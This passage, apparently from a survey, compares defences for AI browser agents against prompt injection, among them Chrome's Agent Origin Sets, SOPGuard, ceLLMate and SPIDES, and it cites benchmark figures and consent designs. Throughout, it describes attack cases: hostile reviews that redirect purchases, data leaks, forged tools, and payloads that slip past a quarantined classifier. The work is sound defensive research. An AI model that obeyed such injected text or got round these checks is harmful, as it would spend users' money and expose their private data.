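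Keeping fewer facts might do less damage to an agent's usefulness. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents wrote the private fact in their notes in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, but in only 25.5% when it didn't. Once the fact was in the notes, agents revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases. Leaving the fact out when the first task didn't require it would have removed a source of leaks without making that task harder.

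## Rules on which sites an agent may read and act on

A browser decides what a script may read by checking the script's origin. An agent that has read pages from several sites has no single origin, so the browser needs another way to decide what the agent may do next. Developers and researchers have proposed rules based on the site the agent wants to use, the source of the text it is about to type, the request its click would send, and the parts of the page it has read.

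### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker warned that a compromised agent with access to every site would in effect be a way around Site Isolation, because it could take data from any site where the user is logged in. Chrome's answer is Agent Origin Sets, a design that limits each task to a list of relevant origins:

1. The planning model proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the user's task. It receives no page content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.
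3. Chrome puts each approved origin in one of two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones.
4. Chrome sends the model content only from these origins. If a shop's page contains a frame from an unrelated advertiser, the model doesn't receive the frame.
5. If the planner wants to open a new origin, or a page moves to one by itself, a variant of the User Alignment Critic first checks that the new origin is relevant.

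An agent could also leak data by writing it into a web address and opening that address. Chrome therefore has a fixed check that restricts addresses the model writes to known, public ones. The user can share other pages with the agent, but the agent can't add an origin to the list without the gating function's approval.

Suppose the user asks the agent to compare a garden hose at two shops and buy the cheaper one. Both shops would be read-writable, and the user's bank would be in neither set. An injection in a review then couldn't make the agent open the bank's site. It could still make the agent carry data from one shop to the other or buy the wrong item, because the task needs both shops and the design doesn't control what happens on approved sites.

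Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not distinguish sites the agent could only read from sites it could also act on. Parker expected to adjust the gating functions after seeing how they affected users' tasks. Google launched auto browse on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). One advertised use of the feature was opening several airline and hotel sites to compare prices.

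Iqbal found a gap in the way Chrome hides frames from the agent. Chrome can leave out an advertisement in a frame because it has its own origin. But many third parties use scripts that write content straight into the page, and the browser gives that content the page's origin. The agent then receives it as if it came from the site itself.

### Trail of Bits' rule

Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule, which it describes as a long-term solution that needs more research. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list would determine what the agent could do:

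- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may send no requests, because there is no way to tell which origin influenced the model's output.

A web search counts as several origins because its results come from many sites. The agent could therefore search only while the list was empty, and after the search it could make no further requests.

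The browser only has to count origins to enforce this rule, so an injection can't change the outcome by persuading a model. But the rule would forbid the price comparison that Google advertised. Once the agent had opened one airline's site, it couldn't open the next. If the user supplied pages from both airlines, the agent could say which flight was cheaper but couldn't book it.

The rule also doesn't protect a site's users from one another. It would have stopped the agent in Trail of Bits' Instagram attack from sending private conversations to an outside server. But the testers noted that the agent could also send the data through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for using the page. The rule would permit that because Instagram would be the only origin on the list.

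### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues allow the agent to use several sites but check the text it writes. Their defence, SOPGuard, works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new from stored text, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text receives the origins of all those items.
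3. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard looks up the origins of the text. If the text isn't in the database, SOPGuard asks the model where it came from.
4. If any of those origins differs from the page's, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

The new text's origin set is the union of the origin sets of the items used to produce it. SOPGuard interrupts when that set contains any origin other than the destination's.

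SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by labelling each new text with every origin the agent had read so far. But after the agent had visited a bank, that method would flag even a harmless forum reply that used only the forum's own text. Wang and colleagues therefore accept some errors in the model's labels to reduce false alarms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human annotators' labels, GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to 10 origins, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

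With SOPGuard, BrowserOS made no unauthorized transfers on SOPBench and completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. But the model that supplies the labels has read the attacker's page, so an injection can try to make it attribute stolen data to the destination site. When Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on 100 cases, the leak rate rose only slightly, and the automated attacks needed many more attempts than before. One reason is that an attack has to make the model both leak the data and mislabel it. Stronger attacks may be possible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge and as the history of other defences against adaptive attacks suggests.

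SOPGuard also checks only the text the agent writes, so it would miss the leaks in AgentTell, where agents revealed private facts through their clicks.

### ceLLMate

An agent can take very different actions on a single site, such as viewing a basket or placing an order. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *CELLMATE* that the two sets in Chrome's design are too coarse to separate these actions. Their system, ceLLMate, can permit one action and forbid another on the same site.

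Rules about clicks can't reliably control which sites an agent reads and acts on, because what a click does depends on the page. Rules about the agent's other tools also have gaps. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, but it reached the site by using a search engine and clicking the result.

ceLLMate checks web requests instead. Whichever button the agent clicks, an order reaches the shop as a request to a particular address. ceLLMate controls these requests in four steps:

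1. The site publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its security-relevant requests and what each one does. One entry might identify the request that shows the basket, and another the request that places an order.
2. The site's developers, or another trusted party, write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model that receives the user's request but no web content chooses the sites and the smallest set of policies that the task needs. It also fills in values such as the maximum price, and the user confirms the result.
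4. A browser extension intercepts each request and blocks those the policies don't allow.

If the user asks for a garden hose without naming a shop, ceLLMate grants no access. An agent limited to orders below $50 could still place two orders for $49 each, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders. Some shops show the total only on the page, so the extension has to read it there and make sure it is up to date before the order is sent.

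Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose policies. The models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. Some errors gave the agent more permission than it needed, and the user would have to notice them when confirming the policies.

The team also wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 operations on GitLab and tested it with scripts that acted as a fully compromised agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which included deleting a project and adding an attacker's access key. Each attack needed an action that the chosen policies forbade, so the test shows that the blocking works, but not that the permitted actions are safe. An agent allowed to post comments can put private data in them, because ceLLMate doesn't track whether hostile text influenced a request or what the request's contents mean.

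### Tools that web pages offer to agents

A site can also describe the actions it offers directly to the agent. WebMCP, a draft from the web standards body W3C, lets a page register tools, such as a checkout tool, that an agent can call instead of looking for the right button.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that origins don't protect these tools, because the advertising and analytics scripts a page loads share an origin with the page's own code. The draft's tool list doesn't record which party registered a tool, so an advertiser's script could remove a shop's checkout tool and register its own under the same name.

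Their defence binds each tool to the party that registered it. The browser gives the registering script a token that other scripts can't forge, and requires that token to replace or remove the tool. The token is a capability of the kind Hardy recommended. In the tests, the defence reduced successful attacks of this kind from 20 out of 20 to none. The prototype simulated the browser's part in JavaScript, so browsers would still have to build it in.

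The token proves that a script registered a tool, but not that the script is trustworthy. A malicious script can register its own tool and receive an equally valid token. The resulting trust labels were therefore useless against injections hidden in tool descriptions. Of 80 such attacks, 69 succeeded without a defence and 71 succeeded with labels alone.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a quarantined model that inspects tool descriptions and results. It stopped all 80 attacks in descriptions and 78 of 80 in results. But unlike the quarantined model in Willison's design, it passes on any text it classifies as harmless, so the protection depends on how accurately it classifies text. Attackers who knew its instructions got past it with 15 of 16 payloads by moving the misleading text into the tool's name.

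Removing a malicious tool also doesn't remove its output from the agent's history. In one test, a tool's output contained an instruction to make a bank transfer. When the browser deleted the tool as the user moved to another page, the attack's success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. It fell to zero when the system also stopped trusting the output left in the history.

Lee and colleagues say that browsers can tell scripts on the same page apart only if they identify each script reliably and sites declare which scripts they trust.

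### Labels on parts of a page

A shop's page may contain the shop's prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card, all under one origin. A rule based on origins has to treat all three alike. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each part of a page its own label. Like CaMeL, it uses information-flow control, but it has to apply the labels to pages and clicks instead of tools with fixed meanings.

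The user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites add the labels to their pages' code. A label has two parts:

- Integrity, `I`, is Trusted if the operator vouches for the content and Untrusted if not, as with a customer's review.
- Readers, `R`, are the parties allowed to receive the content. They can include the user and any number of origins. Content is public if every origin may receive it.

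An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If no containing element has a label, SPIDES treats the unlabelled element as trusted and public. SPIDES treats everything from an origin outside the user's list as untrusted and public, whatever labels that site supplies.

SPIDES also keeps a label for everything the agent's main model has read so far, with the parts `I_ctx` and `R_ctx`. This label starts as trusted and public. Before the model receives a page, SPIDES replaces part of it with a variable if showing that part would make the agent's label stricter. The condition is:

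`(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊈ R`

The second half means that somebody currently allowed to receive what the agent knows isn't allowed to receive this content.

The model can pass a hidden value's variable to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another variable, or it can read the value itself, which changes the agent's label. Reading untrusted text makes `I_ctx` untrusted, and reading private text reduces `R_ctx` to `R_ctx ∩ R`, the readers in both sets. The label never becomes looser during a task.

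SPIDES then applies two policies to the agent's actions. Here `o` is the origin that would receive the data, and `I_arg` and `R_arg` are the combined labels of any variables the agent puts into the action.

- Trusted Action: `I_ctx = Trusted and I_arg = Trusted`. No untrusted content may have influenced the action.
- Permitted Flow: `o ∈ R_ctx ∩ R_arg`. The receiving origin must be an allowed reader of everything the action might reveal.

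Which policy applies depends on the action and the site.

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the page | None |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted site | Trusted Action |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on any other site | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Running the agent's own JavaScript | Never allowed |

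If an action fails its requirement, SPIDES asks the user, except that it always blocks the agent's own JavaScript. The rule is stricter for trusted sites because Zverev and colleagues assume the user has accounts only there, so any click might place an order or delete something. SPIDES doesn't try to detect whether the user is logged in, which would be hard because a login can come from another company's service or from cookies shared between parts of a site.

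### The shop page, step by step

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a page that sells earbuds. The operator has marked the product's name and price as trusted. A customer's review, which contains an instruction to email a stranger, is marked as untrusted. The page also shows the last digits of the user's saved card, which only the user and shop.com may read.

1. The agent's label starts as trusted and public. The model sees the name and price, but SPIDES hides both the review and the card behind variables.
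2. The model asks to see the card. The agent's label becomes trusted, with only the user and shop.com as readers. The review stays hidden because it is untrusted.

The published example ends there, but the policies determine what could happen next. The agent can still click the shop's buttons, because it has seen only trusted content. If it then asks to see the review, the agent's label becomes untrusted, and SPIDES treats its actions as possibly chosen by the attacker. Any click on the shop's site then needs the user's approval, and so does opening the user's webmail to send the email. The agent may still type the card's digits into a form on shop.com, which is allowed to read them, but it can't submit the form without approval. Typing them into a form on an unlisted site fails both policies.

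SPIDES is less strict before the agent sees the review. As long as the agent has seen only trusted content, Trusted Action is enough, so it could type the card's digits into a form on another site without asking. Zverev and colleagues allow this because no attacker could have influenced the decision. This rule lets the agent carry out legitimate requests but doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes.

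SPIDES works with agents that read a text version of the page. An agent that works from screenshots would need another way to hide the review.

### The MicroNet results

Existing benchmarks lacked labelled pages and ordinary tasks that required moving data between sites. Zverev and colleagues therefore built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to make the agent do something unauthorized, and the other half are meant to make it leak private data. The hostile text comes from attackers' own sites, other users' posts and frames.

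The researchers assumed the worst case, that the main model would obey any attacker's instruction that reached it. As soon as one did, the test software replaced the model's next actions with a sequence the attacker would have chosen, so a defence got no credit if the model happened to ignore the instruction. For the six attacks that planted false data, the researchers used the models' own answers, because the software couldn't predict which questions the agent would ask about that data.

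They ran every task and attack five times with each of five models. The table combines the different types of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, SOPGuard | Attacks that worked, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
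| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |

SPIDES stopped every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks. Its rules block these attacks as long as the labels are correct, and the researchers built and labelled the test sites themselves. The test is good evidence that the software enforces the policies, but it can't show how well SPIDES would work with labels from thousands of site operators.

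The completion rates also assume that the user approves every legitimate request. With the two Claude Opus models, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard, partly because it avoided some refusals by hiding text from the model. These refusals came from the provider's safety filters, which stopped some tasks when the model could see passwords or phishing messages, so this part of SPIDES's advantage was unrelated to prompt injection.

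Content masking let through 4.6% to 6.8% of the attacks, all of them data injections. A version of masking that also kept the quarantined model's answers hidden stopped every attack, as SPIDES did, but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. SPIDES completed more because the agent could look at a hidden value when it needed to and accept tighter limits afterwards.

Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. SOPGuard only checks for text moving between origins, but half of the attacks sought an unauthorized action, so these rates aren't a fair measure of whether it does what its designers intended. Even if it had stopped every leak, up to 50% of the attacks could still have succeeded. All five results are above 50%, though, so some leaks must have succeeded too.

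### Whether to extend the same-origin policy

Trail of Bits and Wang and colleagues both want to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Trail of Bits argues that developers already understand the policy and have decades of experience with it. Wang and colleagues want to preserve its distinction between automatic transfers and those a user chooses to make. When SOPGuard asks for approval, the user again decides whether to allow a transfer that would otherwise be automatic.

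Zverev and colleagues say that restoring the policy is neither sufficient, because an attack can stay within one site, nor necessary, because many legitimate tasks require data to move between sites.

Two tasks test these claims. In the first, the user asks an agent to buy a hose from a trusted shop, where a hostile review contains an instruction to buy a gift card instead. In the second, the user asks the agent to collect laptop specifications from several shops and put them in an online notes app. The table shows what each rule would do alone, without Chrome's critic or purchase confirmations.

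| Rule | Gift card order prompted by the review | Copying specifications to the notes app |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | Allows it, because the agent has read only the shop | Blocks it at the second site |
| SOPGuard | Allows it, because no text moves between origins | Asks the user |
| Agent Origin Sets | Allows it, because the shop is read-writable | Allows it if every site is on the list |
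| ceLLMate | Allows it if the order fits the purchase policy | Allows it if the policies cover every site |
| SPIDES | Hides the review, and asks the user if the agent has read it | Allows it if the agent doesn't read untrusted text |

The condition in the last cell matters for shops outside the user's trusted list. The agent can copy their specifications as hidden variables, because the text is public. If it has to read the specifications to decide which laptop is best, it needs approval to save the answer in a trusted notes app.

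MicroNet contains similar cases. In one, a direct message on a social network contains instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address never leaves the site, so SOPGuard did not block the attack, which succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES would allow the agent to type the address, since the social network already has it. But the agent must click on a trusted site to publish the change, and that click fails Trusted Action once the agent has read the message. SPIDES stopped all 25 attempts.

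In a legitimate task, the agent had to check the advertised discount on a speaker against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which required carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard triggered an approval request in all 25 runs, while SPIDES completed 21 without one.

Zverev and colleagues are right that the origin is the wrong boundary for these cases, but checking origins does catch one kind of leak that SPIDES can miss. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent asked to summarize a page leaked private data from another site's frame, with no attacker involved. SOPGuard would detect that the text came from another origin. If everything the agent had read was trusted, SPIDES would let the agent type the summary without the user's approval. A browser could apply both checks, but it would then interrupt the user for legitimate transfers too.

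### What SPIDES needs from site operators

SPIDES depends on the operators of trusted sites to label their pages honestly and keep the labels correct as the pages change. It also depends on the user's list. If the user leaves out a site, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and doesn't recognize that a click there might have serious effects. If the user adds a malicious site, its operator can mark hostile instructions as trusted. An attacker who runs a script on a trusted page could also change the labels.

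Even correct labels can't distinguish between people who use the same site. They can specify that a webmail site may receive a message's text, but not which of the site's users may read it. An attack that sends the text to the wrong person through that site could therefore satisfy Permitted Flow.

Zverev and colleagues think most site operators could manage the work, because many already mark up their pages for screen readers. Meng and colleagues argue similarly for their sitemaps, which they compare to the files that specify what search engines may visit. ceLLMate's protection fails where a sitemap is missing or wrong.

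Iqbal disagrees, partly because sites have been slow to adopt established security measures. A more basic objection is that operators can't label everything in advance, because third-party scripts add and change content after the page loads. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element. On average, third parties accounted for 22.7% of a page's elements, compared with 10% under the browser's usual attribution by origin. Across all the pages, attribution by origin missed 58.7% of third-party elements, including about 90% of those that accept text. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because Iqbal's method counts a company's second domain, such as the one Sam's Club uses for images, as a third party.

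This is a particular problem for SPIDES because it trusts unlabelled content on trusted sites. In Iqbal's example, an honest insurer's script adds promotional text written by outside brokers to a page that compares insurance quotes. If the page's operator hasn't marked that area as untrusted, SPIDES would give the agent a broker's hostile instruction as trusted text. Treating unlabelled content as untrusted would be safer, but it would hide most of a page until its operator had labelled it.

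Iqbal's own system, INTACT, works without help from site operators. It records which script created or changed each element, shows the planner one element at a time and asks the user before acting on a third party's element. Only 12.8% of Iqbal's attacks got past the planner, and those could at most produce a request for the user's consent. But INTACT trusts everything the site itself supplies, including a stranger's review stored on a shop's server. Showing the planner one element at a time stops the review from influencing a click elsewhere on the page, although INTACT can't detect that a stranger wrote it. The shop's operator does know this and could label the review.

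## When the user's consent is required

SPIDES, SOPGuard and INTACT ask the user when their rules don't allow an action outright, so part of their protection depends on how people answer. A program can get permission by interrupting the user with a dialog, or by treating something the user does anyway, such as choosing a file, as permission.

### The file picker

When a user uploads a file to a web page, the file comes from the user's disk, which the renderer can't read. If the browser process handed over any file a renderer named, an attacker who controlled the renderer could upload the user's tax returns. Refusing every request would also be a poor solution. Barth and colleagues mention a product that ran Firefox in a virtual machine, where the browser couldn't read any of the user's files, even a photo the user wanted to post.

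The 2008 version of Chromium handled an upload in four steps:

1. The user clicks the upload button on a page.
2. The browser process opens the file picker, a window that lists the user's files. The renderer has no part in drawing it.
3. The user chooses a file, and the browser process records that this renderer may upload it.
4. When the renderer asks to upload a file, the browser process checks the request against that record.

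When a user chooses a file for a site, that choice grants the site access, so the browser shows no separate permission dialog. Dragging a file onto the page also grants access. The permission lasts as long as the renderer does, which is often until the user closes the tab.

When a user chose a file to upload, Chromium treated that choice as permission to upload the file to any web site. An attacker who already controlled the renderer could therefore have sent the file to a site the user didn't intend, but couldn't have gotten a second file unless the user chose that one too.

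Barth and colleagues took the idea from the "powerbox" in the DarpaBrowser, the research browser that gave its renderer capabilities. A powerbox is a trusted component that can open all of the user's files and passes on only the ones the user picks. Hardy's compiler went wrong because a user could name a file they had no right to write to, and the compiler would write to it using its own right. With a powerbox, picking a file both names it and grants the right to use it.

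### Buttons that grant permission

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea from files to cameras, locations, clipboards and other resources that belong to the user. By then, Mac OS X and Windows 8 had adopted powerboxes for choosing files, but phones still used text to request most other permissions. Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it and then granted them permanently. iOS showed a dialog the first time an app tried to use a resource.

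An access control gadget is a button that belongs to the operating system but sits inside an app's window. When the user presses a camera gadget, the system takes one picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't wait and take a picture later, when the phone is pointing at something else.

The press counts as consent only if the user made it and could see what the button did. The system therefore protects the gadget in several ways:

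- An app can't draw on a gadget, and the gadget stops working if anything covers part of it.
- A gadget becomes active only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so it can't suddenly appear where the user is about to click.
- Only a physical device, such as a mouse or touchscreen, can press a gadget. Apps can't generate clicks for one another.
- An advertisement or other embedded app can't use gadgets unless the app around it allows that.

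An experiment with 139 people suggests that the system needs to control the whole button, including its appearance. An earlier research system let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons, while the system displayed each button's true function next to the cursor. When Roesner and colleagues tested that arrangement, 61% of participants reported not noticing the text by the cursor. Of those who noticed it, only 44% reported seeing that it sometimes contradicted the button. Participants fell for 87% of the attacks. The instructions mentioned the cursor text to about half the participants, but this made no significant difference.

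Roesner and colleagues also reviewed 70 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox that involved access to the user's resources, and judged that their design would have eliminated 61 of them. As in Chromium's vulnerability studies, the designers classified the flaws themselves.

Researchers examined 100 popular Android apps in November 2011 to find out how often an app needs a resource when the user isn't pressing anything. They found 143 uses of protected resources.

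| When the app needed the resource | Uses |
|---|---|
| Directly after a user's action, once or for one session | 89 (62%) |
| On a schedule, such as a regular backup | 11 (8%) |
| At any time, such as when a text message arrives | 12 (8%) |
| For something unrelated to the app's main purpose, such as advertising | 11 (8%) |
| Unknown | 20 (14%) |

Only nine of the 100 apps had a main purpose that required using a resource without the user's action. Roesner and colleagues thought they could reduce that to five, partly by letting users set a schedule with a gadget. A button press could therefore replace most permission dialogs in the phone apps of 2011.

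### How people treat dialogs

A dialog usually appears after the user has decided to do something. Someone who has just pressed "take a picture" will find it pointless to be asked whether the app may use the camera. Roesner and colleagues argue that such questions teach people to click through them, and cite a study of Windows dialogs in which this happened. Users then click through a harmful request as quickly as the harmless ones before it. Security researchers call this habituation, and for AI agents it is often called approval fatigue.

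Asking users less often also has drawbacks. iOS interrupted people less because it generally asked once per resource, but the app could then use that resource at any time. Android asked only at installation, and Roesner and colleagues cite research showing that users paid little attention to the permission lists and understood little of them.

In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues therefore propose choosing how to grant each permission individually instead of using one method for all. Their preliminary evaluation suggests that this would lead to fewer warnings and so less habituation. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly concludes that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for resources an app mostly uses right after the user does something. It recommends asking separately for permission for background use, perhaps when the app starts.

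Gadgets can fail too. A malicious game could use location buttons as the circles in tic-tac-toe, so a player would reveal their location by making a move. Roesner and colleagues accept this risk because dialogs are open to the same kind of trick and more annoying.

Agents add another problem because users may have a lot to read. Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text that an attachment or tool is about to add to the agent's prompt, including text that is invisible on the page. It warns that people are unlikely to read long documents and may accept them blindly, which would make the review "security theater". It expects the method to work better for short texts, or with software that flags suspicious passages.

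### What Chrome's agent must confirm

Chrome's agent asks by dialog. Parker described three kinds of confirmation in December 2025.

| What the agent is about to do | What triggers the request |
|---|---|
| Open a sensitive site, such as one for banking or medical records | A fixed list of sites |
| Sign in with a password saved in Google Password Manager | The use of the password manager |
| Buy or pay for something, send a message, or take another consequential action | A model's judgement |

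A prompt injection can't remove the user's bank from a fixed list. But no list can include every site that holds private information, and a small clinic's booking page could easily be missing. The sign-in request is tied to a particular browser function, so ordinary code can probably trigger it as well, although Parker doesn't say how it works. The model never has direct access to the saved passwords.

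The third kind covers any site but is less certain. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions and that Google is still improving its accuracy on unclear cases. The model has to detect that a click will place an order, and shops label the order button in many ways. Parker gives no figures for how often the agent asks or fails to ask.

Suppose the user has asked for a garden hose and a hostile review makes the agent put a gift card in the basket instead. The shop probably isn't on the list of sensitive sites. If the user has already signed in, the password manager isn't involved either, so only the model's judgement can trigger a request for consent. If it does, the user sees a request to approve a purchase when they expect one. They have to notice that the item is wrong, which is harder than noticing that a purchase is happening.

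Chrome also logs the agent's steps as the agent takes them, and the user can pause the task or take over. This helps a user who is watching, but people use agents partly so that they don't have to watch.

### How many approvals a task takes

In tests on MicroNet by Zverev and colleagues, SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard averaged 0.22. SPIDES requires approval for actions that untrusted content may have influenced and for some transfers of private data, while SOPGuard requires it only when text is about to move from one origin to another. At those rates, a user who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would answer about 37 requests with SPIDES and four with SOPGuard. Zverev and colleagues designed many of the tasks to involve private or untrusted data, so the numbers might differ for ordinary browsing.

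SOPGuard asks for the user's approval less often because it checks less. To compare the defences more fairly, Zverev and colleagues added approval requirements to the others until all of them gave the same guarantees. SOPGuard then had to ask for approval before every consequential action once the agent had untrusted content in its context.

The result was measured as task completion under a fixed budget of approvals. With a budget of `k`, a task counts as completed only if the agent finishes it with at most `k` approval requests. With a budget of zero, the agent has to finish without asking the user anything. A higher budget lets the agent finish more tasks but gives the user more requests to answer.

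SPIDES generally completed the most tasks when the budget for user approvals was small. With up to eight approvals per task, it completed more than SOPGuard or content masking with every model. It needs fewer approval requests for the same protection because an agent that never looks at the hidden reviews can click around a shop without asking the user.

Agents looked at an average of 1.10 to 2.73 hidden values per task, depending on the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, every later click on a trusted site needs approval, even if the user isn't logged in there.

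The study assumes a user who never makes a mistake. The test software approved every request in the runs without an attack, and refused any request the attacker had influenced in the runs with one. When the attack planted false data, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether the attacker had influenced the request. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, but some may have failed only because the software correctly refused a request.

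The software had information about which instructions came from the attacker, but a real user sees only that the agent wants to click a button. Most of the user's earlier requests from the agent will have been harmless. If users approved one in 10 requests that came from an attacker, about one in 10 attacks that needed a single approval would succeed. Counting approvals can't show how often people would make that mistake. Researchers would have to mix real attacks in with harmless requests and see how people answer.

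The budget is still useful for comparing designs. If two designs would protect a user who never makes mistakes equally well, the one that asks for consent less often gives a real user fewer chances to stop paying attention.

### Whether agents can have a file picker

Some published agent designs already rely on the user's choices in a similar way. Anthropic's Claude Cowork works in a folder that the user selects. Chrome's agent can use pages that the user chooses to share with it. SPIDES accepts documents that the user supplies with a task, such as notes or login details, each with a label listing who may read it. In MicroNet, the label on a document with login details for one site listed only the user and that site. Unlike Chromium's file picker in 2008, such a label limits where the data may go as well as what the agent gets. The limit applies fully only once untrusted content may have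 influenced the agent.

Trail of Bits suggests a comparable act for accounts, in which the user logs in again inside the agent's separate browser whenever a task requires it. It counts this as added friction, whereas the user had to choose a file anyway.

For purchases, the closest equivalent to a file picker is an option that Chrome already has. Instead of asking for permission, the agent can stop at the payment page and let the user place the order with their own click, as in an ordinary browser. But a file picker lets the user choose the item in a window that the browser controls, whereas here the user has to check a basket the agent filled, on a shop's page that may contain an attacker's text.

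SOPGuard has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compare an approved transfer to a user's own copying and pasting, but a user who copies an address from one tab to another chooses both the text and the destination. Clicking "approve" on SOPGuard's request involves neither choice, so it is weaker evidence that the user wanted the transfer.

The main objection to a file picker for agents is that a user who delegates a task no longer chooses the file. That choice can serve as permission because the upload can't happen without it, but people use an agent so that it will choose and click for them. Playwright, the browser-control software that SPIDES uses, has a tool for uploading files, so software can supply the file instead of a person using the picker. Access control gadgets have the same problem. They work only because no program can press them, and pressing buttons is much of what a browser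 agent does. If the system accepted the agent's clicks, a click would no longer show what the user wanted, but if it refused them, the user would have to come back for every gadget.

Roesner and colleagues saw a smaller version of this problem in apps that act while the user is away, and acknowledged that such access is harder to keep to the minimum. They proposed having the user set conditions in advance, such as a time or a place. People seem to expect permissions to work this way. In a survey of 186 people, 62% wrongly believed that an app designed to text people after a missed call could send messages only then. Android let it send them at any time, and 74% thought the app should have had the narrower permission.

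ceLLMate comes closest to this for agents, because the user confirms its limits, such as one order below $50 at a named shop, before the agent reads any pages. The user answers one question at the start, when no attacker has had a chance to influence it, instead of several during the task. The approval is less precise than one for a command in Jing's system, which covers only the exact bytes that will run. A gift card for $40 from the same shop would fit the limits as well as a hose does, unless the shop's policies tell the two apart.

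Setting conditions in advance also requires the user to know what they want. A user who names the shop, the hose and the highest price has chosen almost as precisely as one who picks a file. But a request for a good hose from any shop leaves those choices to the agent, and ceLLMate then grants no access. The agent could search first and then ask the user to confirm a shop and product, but by then it would have read pages that an attacker may have written.

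## What separation costs

An approval request takes some of the user's attention. Separation also uses memory and processor time or, in an AI agent, extra calls to a model. Developers have to build and maintain the boundary, and some existing pages and programs stop working when their parts no longer share a process. Chrome's Site Isolation is the best-documented case, because Google measured it on ordinary users' computers.

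### Five years of engineering

Site Isolation took five years to build. Reis and colleagues count about 4,000 commits (recorded sets of code changes) from around 350 contributors, who added or changed about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. Twenty people made 72% of the commits. Provos and colleagues had needed only about 4,000 new or changed lines to split OpenSSH.

Much of the effort went into features unrelated to security. Printing, screen readers, developer tools and keyboard focus had all relied on every frame of a page being in one process. Mouse clicks also became harder to handle, because the browser process now has to work out which renderer should receive each one. When a page's styling makes that unclear, the browser process sends only the click's position to the outer page's renderer, which identifies the frame there.

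### Memory in everyday use

For two weeks in October 2018, Google compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows, one with Site Isolation and one without. Each percentile in the table is the value below which that percentage of measurements fall.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
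| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same for back and forward navigation, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Total memory rose by only 9% to 13%, although the number of renderer processes rose by 40% to 50%. Site Isolation mostly divides the same work among more processes, so each one uses less memory. The two groups loaded about the same number of pages and had nearly the same number of tabs open, so lighter browsing doesn't explain the result.

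Sharing processes between pages from the same site also kept the number of processes down. Without sharing, Reis and colleagues estimate that the 99th percentile could have reached about 80 renderer processes. Chrome puts a frame in an existing process for its site whenever it can. It shares processes between whole tabs only after the process count passes a limit that depends on the computer, because several heavy pages in one process run slowly. But when frames from the same site share a process, one that is slow or crashes can affect the others.

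### Hiding the delay

The share of navigations that moved to a different process rose from about 6% before Site Isolation to 56% after it. Starting a process takes time, so Chrome starts the new one while it waits for the network to deliver the page. It also keeps a spare renderer running, which any site can use immediately. When a page uses the spare, Chrome prepares another in the background.

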